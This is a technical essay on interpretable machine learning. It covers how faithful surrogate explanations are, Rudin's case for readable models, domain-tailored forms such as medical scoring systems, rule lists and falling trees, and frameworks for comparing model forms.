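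iBreakDown compares the joint effect of each pair of features with the sum of their separate effects. If the difference is larger than either separate effect, it normally reports the pair as an interaction. Gosiewska and Biecek used it to explain 50 predictions from each of four models on each of 28 datasets, 5,600 in total. They report that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their own tables add up to 36%:

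| Complex model | Explanations with an interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees with one split (additive) | 15% |
| Boosted trees of depth 2 | 33% |
| Boosted trees of depth 3 | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

The first row should be close to zero, because an additive model has no interactions to find. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these false detections to correlated features. Nearly all the false detections come from four datasets. Without those four, the figure for the additive model falls to 1% and the figure for the random forest is 52%, so correlation probably doesn't explain most of the interactions found in the forests.

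The average also hides large differences between datasets. For random forests, all 50 explanations contained an interaction on Monk 1 and Monk 2, but none did on Monk 3. A linear surrogate may therefore be adequate on one dataset and misleading for every case on another. Rules aren't always better, because describing a sum of many small effects would take a long list of rules.

### Twelve ways to summarize a random forest

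In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) made the kind of comparison between forms that the LIME paper had left for later. They trained random forests on 28 regression and 39 classification datasets and tried to summarize each forest with up to 12 methods. To keep the summaries similar in size, they usually required each leaf of a tree to contain at least 10% of the training cases, which allows at most about ten leaves, and they limited the other methods in roughly comparable ways where they could.

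For regression, the best method was SLIM, a tree with a separate additive model in each leaf. Its predictions were closest to the forest's on 23 of the 28 datasets. A single linear model was among the three closest methods on 14 datasets but beat SLIM on only three. For classification, the best method on average was inTrees, which takes rules from the forest's trees, simplifies them and arranges the best in a rule list.

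| Classification datasets | Closest to the forest on average |
|---|---|
| All 39 | rule list (inTrees) |
| 13 with the fewest rows | rule list (inTrees) |
| 13 with the most features | rule list (inTrees) |
| 13 with the fewest features | tree built with statistical tests (CTree) |
| 13 with the most rows | CART tree |

Mairhöfer and colleagues present the differences between these groups as descriptive. They didn't run SLIM or the linear model on classification data, because the SLIM software handled only regression and a linear classifier would have needed extra decision rules. The change from trees with additive leaves to rule lists therefore doesn't prove that rules suit classification.

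Artificial data, where the true pattern is known, give a clearer picture:

| True pattern | Closest to the forest |
|---|---|
| Sum of linear effects | linear model, or a tree that stayed unsplit with a linear model at its root |
| Different features matter in two subgroups | weighted rules (SIRUS) |
| Product of two waves | tree with additive leaves (SLIM) |
| Exponential effects and interactions | weighted, overlapping rules (node harvest) |
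| One of two features, but not both | rules plus linear terms (RuleFit) |

The first and last rows fit the earlier theory about which forms express which patterns. The second row is more surprising because a tree with additive leaves could express the subgroups with one split. But the surrogates were imitating the forest, which may have learned the subgroups only roughly from its 200 training cases.

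SLIM's advantage in regression comes with added complexity that the study's measure misses, because it counts SLIM's splits but not the coefficients in its leaves. With five leaves and ten features, linear leaves could contain 55 numbers, including the constants. Mairhöfer and colleagues therefore recommend the single linear model when it imitates the forest about as well, because the reader then has only one set of coefficients to learn.

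They also measured whether each summary used the same features as the forest. The best method by this measure selected the forest's most typical tree. But in regression that tree's predictions were relatively far from the forest's, and on one artificial dataset it had 671 splits. ART, which builds a new tree to resemble the forest's structure, used only three or four splits on the artificial regression data but also matched the forest's predictions less closely. No form was best at all three of matching predictions, matching the features used and staying small.

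### Can the dataset predict whether extraction will work?

Some people use extracted trees to make predictions as well as to explain the complex model. They hope that a tree trained on a neural network's predictions will be more accurate than one trained directly on the data. Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, tested whether they could predict when this will happen from a dataset's characteristics.

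They used 27 public datasets and trained CART trees both ways in 50 rounds per dataset. The complex models were single neural networks or committees of networks. With the best complex model in each round, extraction usually won on 10 of the 27 datasets. When they recoded every feature into yes-or-no columns, it usually won on 11.

They then tried to predict the winner for each dataset from the other 26, using characteristics such as the number of rows, features and classes. The table compares the number of correct predictions with the number they would have got by always guessing that extraction would lose.

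| Features | Complex models included | Correct predictions | Always guessing "lose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | best in each round | 19 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Yes-or-no | best in each round | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Original | all | 19 of 27 | 21 of 27 |
| Yes-or-no | all | 25 of 27 | 20 of 27 |

Extraction was more likely to help on datasets with many rows and features but few classes. The prediction worked well only when Löfström and Johansson recoded the features, so the columns of a dataset matter as well as the underlying cases. Even with recoding, the evidence is limited. The best result beat guessing by five datasets, and they used a different setting of the prediction tree for each row of the table.

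A faithful surrogate can also be less accurate than a model of the same form trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs. A linear regression fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. Someone who wants a linear model for making decisions should therefore train it on the outcomes, even when a good surrogate is available.

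### Fidelity depends on the patients

Suppose the surrogate for the hospital's complex model is the single rule "predict readmission if the patient has diabetes". It disagrees with the complex model only about diabetics under 70. On a ward where half the patients have diabetes and 10% of the diabetics are under 70, the two models disagree on 5% of patients, so fidelity is 95%. On another ward where half the patients have diabetes but 90% of the diabetics are under 70, they disagree on 45% of patients, so fidelity is 55%.

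Neither model changes between the two wards, but the surrogate explains the complex model well for one group of patients and badly for the other, so the quality of the explanation depends on the dataset even when the models are fixed. The rule is equally easy to read on both wards, as a defender of the class claim can point out, but people read a surrogate to understand the complex model, and on the second ward they would misunderstand it almost half the time. A surrogate with both conditions avoids this problem because it agrees with the complex model on every patient.

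Eshbaugh found a similar effect with California house prices, using a network trained on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. Linear fidelity, the share of the variance in the network's predictions that a linear model reproduces, was about 0.65 for similar districts but 0.289 for the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network behaves very nonlinearly for the poorest tenth. Part of the drop may come from the measure, because the same error is a larger share of the variance when a group's predictions vary less.

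For the richest tenth, fidelity was again about 0.65, but the surrogate now predicted prices better than the network did. The high fidelity meant only that the surrogate's predictions were close to those of a network that had become less accurate.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. They simplified part of a trained network instead of fitting a separate tree or linear model, then compared the simplified and original versions on new kinds of input.

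In one experiment, small transformers learned to close brackets in the right order. Some of a transformer's internal vectors determine which earlier brackets affect its prediction, and Friedman and colleagues compressed these vectors to four dimensions. The compressed network almost always made the same prediction as the original on bracket structures from the training data, but it often disagreed on new structures, where the original was still almost perfect. Someone who studied only the compressed network would therefore underestimate how well the original generalizes.

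A simplification can also err by doing better than the model it is meant to explain. A different simplification, which put all the weight on a single earlier bracket, matched the original closely at the nesting depths seen in training but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not clearly change on more deeply nested Java. The gaps were largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. When they simplified one component important for copying such words, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages.

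The loss seems to depend on how different the new data are. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested tools that describe a language model's internal activity with a learned dictionary of features. In both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, the tools lost less faithfulness on text from a different period than on text from a different domain or text designed to mislead the model.

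A fidelity score should therefore come with a description of the cases used to measure it. The hospital should measure fidelity on its own patients, and separately for groups such as younger diabetics, because a high average can hide a group for which the surrogate is usually wrong.

### Explain the model or replace it?

Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on surrogates for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. A surrogate can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original model. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case in ten, and the reader may not know which cases those are.

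A surrogate may match the original model's predictions but use different features. In Rudin's example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A surrogate could imitate it fairly well with a rule about race, although the original doesn't use race. Rudin proposes calling surrogates summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

Rudin would instead use a readable model from the start. COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts, has more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes application that required a black box.

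The argument that surrogates must be wrong is strongest for global ones. A local rule, such as "70 or over and diabetic", can be exactly right about the cases it covers and still be unable to replace the original model, because it makes no prediction for other cases. But proving that a rule has no exceptions can take far too long for a real network, so methods such as Anchors require only a high estimated probability that the rule holds.

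Those who explain black boxes also reply that they often can't replace the model. Guidotti and colleagues have in mind a court case about an automated decision, or a manufacturer testing a component that contains machine learning. In both situations, people may be able to query the model as often as they like but not see inside it. Rudin accepts that companies profit from keeping models secret and thinks only policy can change this. Until it does, people who are refused loans by secret models will still need explanations.

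Ribeiro and colleagues add that an explanation method that works on any model helps people choose between models and find their faults. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on test data. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A surrogate doesn't have to be perfect for this purpose, because the developer can check whether a word matters by deleting it and running the original classifier again.

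Rudin's point about features is harder to answer, and newer evidence supports it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined whether researchers can explain closed language models, such as GPT and Gemini, by studying open ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. On four classification tasks, models with similar predictions could differ sharply in which parts of the input had caused those predictions. But users can measure this difference if the closed model reveals the probabilities of its most likely outputs, so they don't have to simply trust a surrogate's choice of features.

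Much of the dispute is therefore about who is choosing. A hospital that hasn't yet bought a model can follow Rudin's advice if a readable one is accurate enough for its needs, and would gain little from adding a surrogate to a black box. A patient or regulator dealing with somebody else's model can't choose a readable one instead. They can use a surrogate to find questions to ask about the model, but before relying on the surrogate for one person's case, they should check it against the original model on similar cases.

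## What is gained and lost by designing the form for one domain?

A hospital that builds its own model can choose between a tree and a linear model, and it can also shape the model to suit its users and what they know about their subject. Rudin (2018) makes the main argument for shaping the model this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

The first premise is that interpretability means different things in different domains, from which Rudin infers that no single definition can serve every purpose. For example, a few if-then rules may suit a bail hearing, but a few pixels don't explain anything about a photograph. The second is that an interpretable model is, in practice, one whose form is constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with known facts about the subject. If both premises hold, modellers should take the constraints from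 the domain.

The inference from the first premise is open to question, because a general definition could leave the reader and the task to be specified later. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* treats the reader this way. The practical conclusion holds regardless, since someone still has to specify both.

On this argument, interpretability is a property of something narrower than a model class but broader than a single dataset. Two hospitals with very different patients may want the same constraints because their doctors work in the same way, even though the fitted models will differ.

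A fact about a domain can lead to a constraint on the model's form. For example, court staff have to type in the 130 or more factors behind a COMPAS score. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. If staff entered only age, sex and number of earlier offences, about 3% would. Rudin notes that such errors have sometimes changed bail decisions. This is a reason to limit the number of inputs, even if extra ones improve accuracy on clean data.

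### What experts will accept

Freitas's position paper *Comprehensible classification models* (2014) compares trees, rules, decision tables, nearest neighbours and Bayesian network classifiers. Each has strengths and drawbacks, so the choice depends on the application. Freitas also warns against judging comprehensibility by size alone. Lage and colleagues cite a supporting case from Lavrač, in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones. A likely reason is that a very short tree leaves out findings that a doctor expects in a diagnosis.

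Freitas recommends *monotonicity constraints*, which force a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature rises, because they make models more acceptable to users. If a few unusual patients lead a tree to predict a lower risk after four admissions than after three, a doctor who sees that branch may reject the whole model. A monotonicity constraint would prevent such a branch. Banks have a similar requirement. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) comes from members of the model-risk staff at Wells Fargo, where a credit model has to agree with business knowledge, for example that a lower credit score means a higher risk of default.

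Experts can also impose the wrong constraint. In the earlier laboratory example, a doctor might insist that a higher blank reading never lower the predicted severity. That would rule out the correct model, and the best remaining linear model would explain only half the variance.

### Points that a doctor can add up

Doctors often estimate risk at the bedside without a computer, so medical scores use small whole numbers. Many of these scores didn't come directly from data. A panel of physicians chose the points for CHADS₂, a stroke score. The designers of SAPS II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, multiplied the weights of a logistic regression by 10 and rounded them. Rounding can change a model's accuracy unpredictably. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, avoid it by searching directly among whole-number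 scores for the one that minimizes

share of patients misclassified + C × number of features used

A tiny extra penalty makes the search choose coefficients of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2. C is the penalty for each feature, so at C = 0.01, an extra feature has to correct the predictions for at least 1% of patients to be included.

Doctors can set hard limits on the score. If only 1% of patients have heart attacks, a model that never predicts one is useless even though it is 99% accurate. Instead of maximizing accuracy, a doctor can set a maximum rate of false alarms, and the method looks for the score that detects the most heart attacks within that limit. Doctors can also cap the number of features, or allow hypertension into the score only if stroke is included too. They can state softer preferences as well, such as letting a disliked feature replace a preferred one only if it adds 2 percentage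 points of accuracy.

Ustun and Rudin prove that whole-number points need not lower training accuracy if the range of allowed points is wide enough. But a wide range makes the points harder to add up, so a doctor who wants very small numbers may still have to give up some accuracy.

*Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* presents a score for sleep apnea that met every requirement set for it. The score adds 18 points for an age of 60 or over, 10 for a body mass index of at least 25 and another 10 if it is at least 40, 8 for snoring, 6 for hypertension, 4 for bronchitis, and 2 each for cataplexy, dozing off in front of the television and being retired. It subtracts 8 for women and predicts apnea when the total is above 19. It detected 61.7% of cases. All the points are even, so halving them and predicting apnea at 10 or more would give the same predictions with easier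 sums.

### A stroke list as short as the old score

CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or similar event. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, wanted a more accurate model that doctors would find no harder to use, so they used the familiar score to decide how long their rule list should be.

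They started with 12,586 patients and more than 4,000 possible features, mostly drugs and diagnoses. A search program collected every rule that had at most two conditions and covered at least 10% of patients. The method then looked for lists that were probable given both the data and a stated preference for about three rules with one condition each. One of the resulting lists was:

| Read in order | Risk of stroke within a year |
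|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

The list has twice as many rules as the stated preference. The target length came from the domain, but the data still influenced the fitted model's length.

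The next table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who didn't.

| Model | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CART tree | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |

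The rule list beat CHADS₂ clearly overall but only slightly among men. Part of its advantage may come from its training data rather than its form, because Letham and colleagues trained the list on this population, while the points in CHADS₂ were already fixed. A scoring system trained on the same patients would have been a fairer comparison. The sparse logistic regression did slightly better than the list, but Letham and colleagues don't count it among the interpretable models.

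Domain knowledge can also supply much of what a method would otherwise have to learn from data. For the tic-tac-toe task discussed earlier, Letham and colleagues set the preferred length to eight rules with three conditions each, which matches the eight winning lines of three squares. Their method found all eight lines and made no mistakes, while CART was 90% accurate.

### Putting the highest risks first

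The stroke list runs only roughly from high risk to low, since the last line has a higher risk than the one before it. Ward staff who have to see the sickest patients first may want a strict order. *Falling rule lists* provide one by requiring that the risk never rise from one line to the next. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to trees. Wherever one side of a split ends in a leaf and the other side continues, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of every leaf further down the other side.

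The hospital's four-leaf tree breaks this rule. None of the patients in its leaf for under-70s were readmitted, but all of the older diabetics further down were. A tree that follows the rule could split on age first, then on diabetes for older patients and repeated admissions for younger ones. It also has four leaves and classifies all eight patients correctly. But constraining the order of the leaves can change who gets help. For an 80-year-old with three admissions and no diabetes, the new tree predicts no readmission, whereas the original predicts readmission.

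The rule list from the same example already satisfies the constraint because one of its rules tests age and diabetes together.

Babbar and colleagues compared falling trees with trees that had no such constraint. Each entry below gives the figure for falling trees first.

| Dataset | Test error | Average tests for a positive case |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 12.6% / 10.2% | 2.43 / 3.33 |
| Mushrooms | 3.0% / 0.7% | 2.51 / 3.63 |
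| Heart disease | 22.3% / 20.3% | 2.70 / 3.26 |
| Credit risk | 29.6% / 29.6% | 2.92 / 2.12 |
| Reoffending | 33.1% / 33.0% | 2.98 / 2.70 |
| Income | 20.4% / 22.7% | 3.39 / 2.94 |

Falling trees reached positive cases in fewer tests on 16 of the 22 datasets in the full comparison. On the other six, including credit risk and reoffending, they took more tests, although the constraint is meant to reach positive cases quickly. The two methods also penalize complexity differently, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. Still, a designer can't assume a constraint will achieve its purpose on a dataset without checking.

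In a case study on deaths in intensive care, the falling trees, trained on yes-or-no columns, classified 66% to 71% of test cases correctly. XGBoost, a standard method for boosted trees, classified 73% correctly on the same columns and 78% on the original measurements. Converting the measurements into yes-or-no columns lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 5 percentage points, more than the 2 points separating it from the best falling tree on those columns.

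### One tree for each variable

In a boosted ensemble, the same measurement may appear in thirty trees with fifteen different cut-offs, so an auditor who wants to know its effect has to read all thirty trees. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, addresses this by allowing each original variable in only one tree.

The method first builds a limited set of candidate features, including simple rules and products of two variables. It then grows small trees one after another, and each tree can use only variables that no earlier tree has used. Finally, it discards the values in the leaves and fits a single sparse logistic regression to all the leaves and any leftover features.

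Krishnamoorthy compared the result with other methods on twelve small and medium-sized datasets, most of them medical.

| Method | Mean AUC | Conditions in the whole model, mean (median) | Mean conditions per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree per variable | 0.830 | 72 (37) | 30 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 (68) | 78 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 (1,034) | 279 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.853 | 13,597 (514) | 29 |

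The comparison with XGBoost favours the new form, whose models were far shorter and scored less than one point lower in AUC. The comparison with the explainable boosting machine is less clear, because that method was the most accurate and its predictions take no more conditions to check. Its very high average number of conditions comes mostly from one dataset with 178 features. The count also treats each small step of a curve as a separate condition, although a person can take in the whole curve at a glance.

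RuleFit, which combines rules with linear terms, nearly matched the new method on AUC and total conditions. The constraint adds a guarantee that separate trees never use the same variable, but by default the leftover features can still share variables. Extending the guarantee to those features lowered the mean AUC to 0.813 and the mean number of conditions to 61.

Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that counting conditions doesn't measure how hard each one is to understand. One rule for heart disease multiplies resting blood pressure by the code for a heart-scan result and tests whether the product is above 290. A cardiologist would struggle to say what that product means, although an auditor can verify the arithmetic.

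### What tailoring costs

Somebody has to choose the constraints, and the resulting optimization problems are often hard for computers to solve. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by adding, removing and rounding variables by hand. Many organizations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

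Rudin adds that in the New York manhole project, being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions considerably. This is good evidence that interpretability can be worth the effort, but weaker evidence for tailoring the model's form to one domain, since an ordinary readable model might have revealed the same errors.

Tailoring also makes models harder to compare. The designs above give readers points, lines, tests per positive case and conditions to inspect, with no way to convert one into another. Rudin compares interpretability to accuracy, which also has many measures for different purposes. But anyone can calculate AUC for both a tree and a scoring system, while a falling order has no obvious counterpart in a scoring system.

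This makes one of Rudin's own proposals harder to enforce: a ban on black boxes in some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A regulator would have to decide what counts as interpretable in each domain. A weaker proposal, to make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, would at least document the alternatives.

A modeller who can choose the form can also choose how the predictions are explained. Babbar and colleagues found an average of 1,248 nearly equivalent falling trees on the reoffending data, but only one on the income data. On breast cancer data, Krishnamoorthy found pairs of rules that used partly different measurements to pick out almost the same patients. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model they find most interpretable. But a lender could also pick the model whose reasons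 sound best in court. One safeguard would be to fix the constraints before fitting and publish the accuracy of the alternatives.

Readers also have to learn each new design, and even two scores for the same illness can differ. In the sleep apnea score above, being 60 adds more points than being female subtracts, but in the one that Rudin and colleagues reproduce, it adds fewer.

### The case for a form that everyone knows

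An auditor who reviews fifty models a year would save time if they all had the same form. Staff who move between hospitals wouldn't need retraining. An unusual curve or weight would also stand out, because readers would have seen many ordinary ones.

Banks have a further reason to standardize. Sudjianto and Zhang cite a 2021 handbook in which a US banking regulator tells examiners to assess whether a bank considers explainability when it rates its AI models. Sudjianto and Zhang propose a common template that gives each form up to 4 stars for qualities such as additivity, sparsity and monotonicity. Generalized linear models get 4 stars overall. Decision trees get 4 for explaining single predictions and 2.5 for explaining the model as a whole.

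A sparse neural network gets the same two overall ratings as a decision tree. Sudjianto and Zhang reason, correctly, that this kind of network divides the cases into segments and applies a linear model in each. But few loan officers would find the network as easy to use as a small tree, so a standard template can make judgements look more comparable than they are.

Familiarity may also matter less than it seems. The business students did best with decision tables, which they had never used, and most finance staff did not choose the scorecards they knew.

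A familiar form can also fit the data badly. CHA₂DS₂-VASc adds three more risk factors to CHADS₂ and still adds up points. Its AUC on the stroke data was 0.677, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂. In an earlier study that Letham and colleagues cite, patients with 8 points had a lower estimated risk than patients with 7 (6.7% against 9.6%). Letham and colleagues suspect that adding up risk factors is a poor model of stroke. However, patients with such high scores are probably rare, so the reversal could be due to chance.

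### How much to tailor

Choosing among familiar model classes is the best-supported approach. It takes little effort, because a modeller can fit a scoring system, a tree and an additive model to the same data and show all three to the people who will use them.

Adding constraints within a familiar class is also well supported, provided someone measures their effect. If an additive model's age curve is only allowed to rise, an auditor can still read the model like any other additive model, so nobody has to learn a new form. The modeller can remove the constraint, refit the model and compare the accuracy. Many useful constraints come from the task more than from the subject, so other domains can reuse them. Bankers may also want points they can add by hand, and fraud investigators may also want the highest risks first.

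There is much less reason to invent a new model class when the data are ordinary tables. Allowing only one tree per variable gave auditors a useful guarantee, but RuleFit was about as accurate with a similar number of conditions. Krishnamoorthy supports the new form by counting conditions, but only a test with auditors could show whether it helps them find more errors.

Images are different. When the features are pixels, even a short tree or a sparse linear model has no parts that a person can interpret, so a new model class was worth designing. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies birds and explains its judgements as experts do, by pointing to parts such as a head or a wing. The network compares parts of a new photograph with typical parts from its training images and adds up the weighted similarities. It was about as accurate as the black box it was based on.

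## What would one framework for choosing among the forms need to contain?

A hospital that has fitted a scoring system, a tree and a rule set to the same records needs a common basis for choosing among them. Several researchers have proposed one, and the most explicit proposal treats every model as something a person builds in small steps.

### Steps, paths and losses

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) starts from how people explain models to each other. They usually present a linear model one coefficient at a time and a tree one split at a time, from the root down.

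A *step* is a small change to a model. The modeller decides which changes count as steps, for example changing one coefficient of a linear model or splitting one leaf of a tree. A *path* is a series of models that starts from the simplest one, such as a linear model whose coefficients are all zero or a tree with a single leaf, and moves one step at a time. Each path has a *loss*, a number that is lower for more interpretable paths. The loss of a model is the lowest loss of any path that leads to it.

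The simplest loss is path length, the number of steps. A linear model with three nonzero coefficients has a loss of 3, because each coefficient has to change at least once. A tree with four leaves also has a loss of 3, because each split adds one leaf. Path length therefore gives the same numbers as two familiar proxies, the number of nonzero coefficients and the number of splits.

Path length can't distinguish between two models of the same size. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two trees that classify irises into two species. Each has three splits and misclassifies two of the 50 flowers. The first split in one tree already sorts most of the flowers correctly, while the first split in the other leaves many errors, so that tree's explanation makes little sense until it is complete. The hospital's trees differ in the same way. The original tree makes 2, 2 and 0 mistakes after its first, second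 and third splits, while the tree that starts with age makes 4, 2 and 0.

Bersimas and colleagues therefore propose a loss that adds up the errors along the path:

loss = γ × c(m₁) + γ² × c(m₂) + … + γᴷ × c(m_K)

Here c(m) is the error of model m on the data, K is the number of steps, and γ is a positive number that the modeller chooses. At γ = 1 all steps count equally, so the hospital's two trees have losses of 4 and 6. If γ is very large, the shortest path is best, and the final error matters only when comparing models of equal length. If γ is close to zero, the first steps matter most, so the best path is one that improves the model as much as possible at each step.

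### Predicting a child's age

Their main example predicts a child's age from height and body weight, which both have a standardized scale and a correlation of 0.9:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × body weight

The mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 2.04 for a model that uses neither feature. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) sets out three ways to build this model. The last column below gives the sum of the errors, which is the loss at γ = 1.

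| Path | Coefficients after each step (height, body weight) | Errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height first | (2.12, 0), (2.12, −0.94) | 1.13, 0.25 | 1.38 |
| Body weight first | (0, −0.94), (2.12, −0.94) | 4.74, 0.25 | 4.99 |
| Height, body weight, height again | (1.70, 0), (1.70, −0.94), (2.12, −0.94) | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 1.28 |

Starting with body weight gives more than twice the error of having no model. Heavier children are usually older, so a coefficient of −0.94 makes sense only for comparing children of the same height. The three-step path has the lowest loss even though it is the longest, because a coefficient of 1.70 is a better first approximation when height is the only feature.

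Once intermediate errors count, the result depends on the data. Suppose height and body weight were unrelated, but the coefficients and the final error stayed the same. The first error on the three-step path would then be 1.31 instead of 0.60, raising the path's loss to 1.99. The two-step path that starts with height would still have a loss of 1.38, so it would become the best explanation of the same model.

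The intermediate errors can also reveal a suppressor variable. In the earlier laboratory example, the model was the reading minus the blank. Using only the blank, with its coefficient of −1, raises the error from 4 to 8. In the fluid example, the model was intake minus output. If intake and output each have a variance of 4, using only output lowers the error from 8 to 4. The two models have the same coefficients, but the paths show that the second coefficient means something different in each.

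Choosing a very large γ makes the measure independent of the data but reduces it to a plain count of coefficients or splits, which does not capture this difference.

The method can also make real models easier to present. Bertsimas and colleagues modelled daily use of a bike-sharing system from weather and calendar features. Their path changed one coefficient at a time for seven steps, so seven numbers describe all seven models. The lasso models, which had one to seven features, needed 28 numbers because every coefficient was readjusted each time. The path was no less accurate, with an average error of 0.145 compared with 0.150 for the lasso models.

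### Is one split worth one coefficient?

Comparing a tree with a linear model requires deciding how much a split counts relative to a coefficient. The hospital's scoring system and its original tree both take three steps, with 2, 2 and 0 mistakes after each in turn. If all steps count equally, their losses are equal at every γ. But a new split affects only the patients in one leaf, while a new coefficient changes the total for everyone who has that feature.

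Which form is easier to read can depend on how hard a coefficient is relative to a split. Suppose readers find a coefficient twice as hard. The hospital's tree is then as hard as 3 splits and its scoring system as hard as 6, so the tree is easier. The counting pattern, "at least three of five symptoms", takes 5 coefficients or 19 splits, so the scoring system is easier, at the equivalent of 10 splits against the tree's 19. The tree would be easier for both patterns only if a coefficient were more than 3.8 times as hard as a split.

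Bertsimas and colleagues describe the choice of step as a modelling choice that reflects what a user considers a simple building block, and they don't specify how a step in one form compares with a step in another. The choice affects the count even within one form. The hospital's scoring system takes three steps if each step sets a coefficient, but four if each step adds one point. Someone could even define a step as "add a trained neural network", and then every network would take one step to build. The framework makes the judgement about simplicity explicit, but someone still has to make it, preferably by timing readers.

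The framework also needs a separate requirement for accuracy, because removing a model's last step never raises its interpretability loss, and a model with no steps has a loss of zero. Bertsimas and colleagues calculate the lowest error possible at each level of interpretability, which they call the price of interpretability. The modeller then decides how much accuracy to give up.

### Short programs as a common language

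In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (2016), Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, who also introduced LIME, argue that no single form offers the right balance of expressiveness and readability, and that different forms probably suit different users and domains. They propose explaining each prediction with a short computer program instead of choosing a form in advance. Linear models, trees, rule lists and rule sets can all be written as programs, and so can mixtures of them.

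The language has features, numbers, arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and if-then-else, but no loops or variables. As in LIME, the method looks for a program that agrees with the complex model on altered versions of the case.

The search uses *simulated annealing*. The algorithm repeatedly adds, removes or replaces a part of the program. It keeps changes that improve agreement and sometimes keeps changes that reduce it, though less often as the search goes on. This helps it avoid getting stuck on a program that no single change can improve.

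A program can have at most seven *nodes*. If every feature, number and operator counts as one node, the earlier patterns have the following lengths. R stands for repeated admissions, O for an age of 70 or over and D for diabetes.

| Program | Nodes |
|---|---|
| if A then B else C | 4 |
| R or (O and D) | 5 |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | 7 |
| 2 × R + O + D ≥ 2 | 9 |
| A + B + C + D + E ≥ 3 | 11 |

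This gives the forms a common unit, which the step framework lacks. But the limit allows the second program and not the fourth, although the two make identical predictions. The unit also depends on the language's vocabulary. If the language had a feature for the number of symptoms, the last program would become "symptoms ≥ 3", which has three nodes.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* compares interpretability to description length and has the same difficulty. In theory, switching between general programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for long programs, but it can exceed the length of a seven-node program.

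Singh and colleagues demonstrated the method on census data and hospital readmission data, using a decision tree, a random forest and a logistic regression as the complex models. For one person in the census data, the program left out education, which was on the tree's path but didn't affect the prediction. For one hospital patient, the program almost matched the tree but assumed the patient was alive. Random forests needed more complicated programs than trees. Singh and colleagues left user studies for future work, so these examples don't show whether people find an "or" as easy as a "+", or whether doctors can read the programs.

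### Defining interpretability by symmetry

Two proposals from 2026 define interpretability by *symmetries*, which are changes that leave something else the same, as turning a circle leaves its shape the same. *The Standard Interpretable Model* expresses its requirements about shared concepts and manageable reasoning as three symmetry conditions.

The condition on meaning is that a concept in the model must change in the same direction as the reader's concept. If a change to the records makes a doctor consider a patient more frail, the model's frailty score must also rise, by any amount. The condition on what the model may use is that a change that affects none of the shared concepts must not affect the prediction.

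The remaining condition restricts how the model combines concepts, and it can describe several forms in the same terms:

| Form | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Linear | The prediction at any point equals the average of the predictions at equal distances on either side |
| Sparse | Changing an unused feature has no effect |
| Constant within regions, like a tree | Moving a case within its region has no effect |

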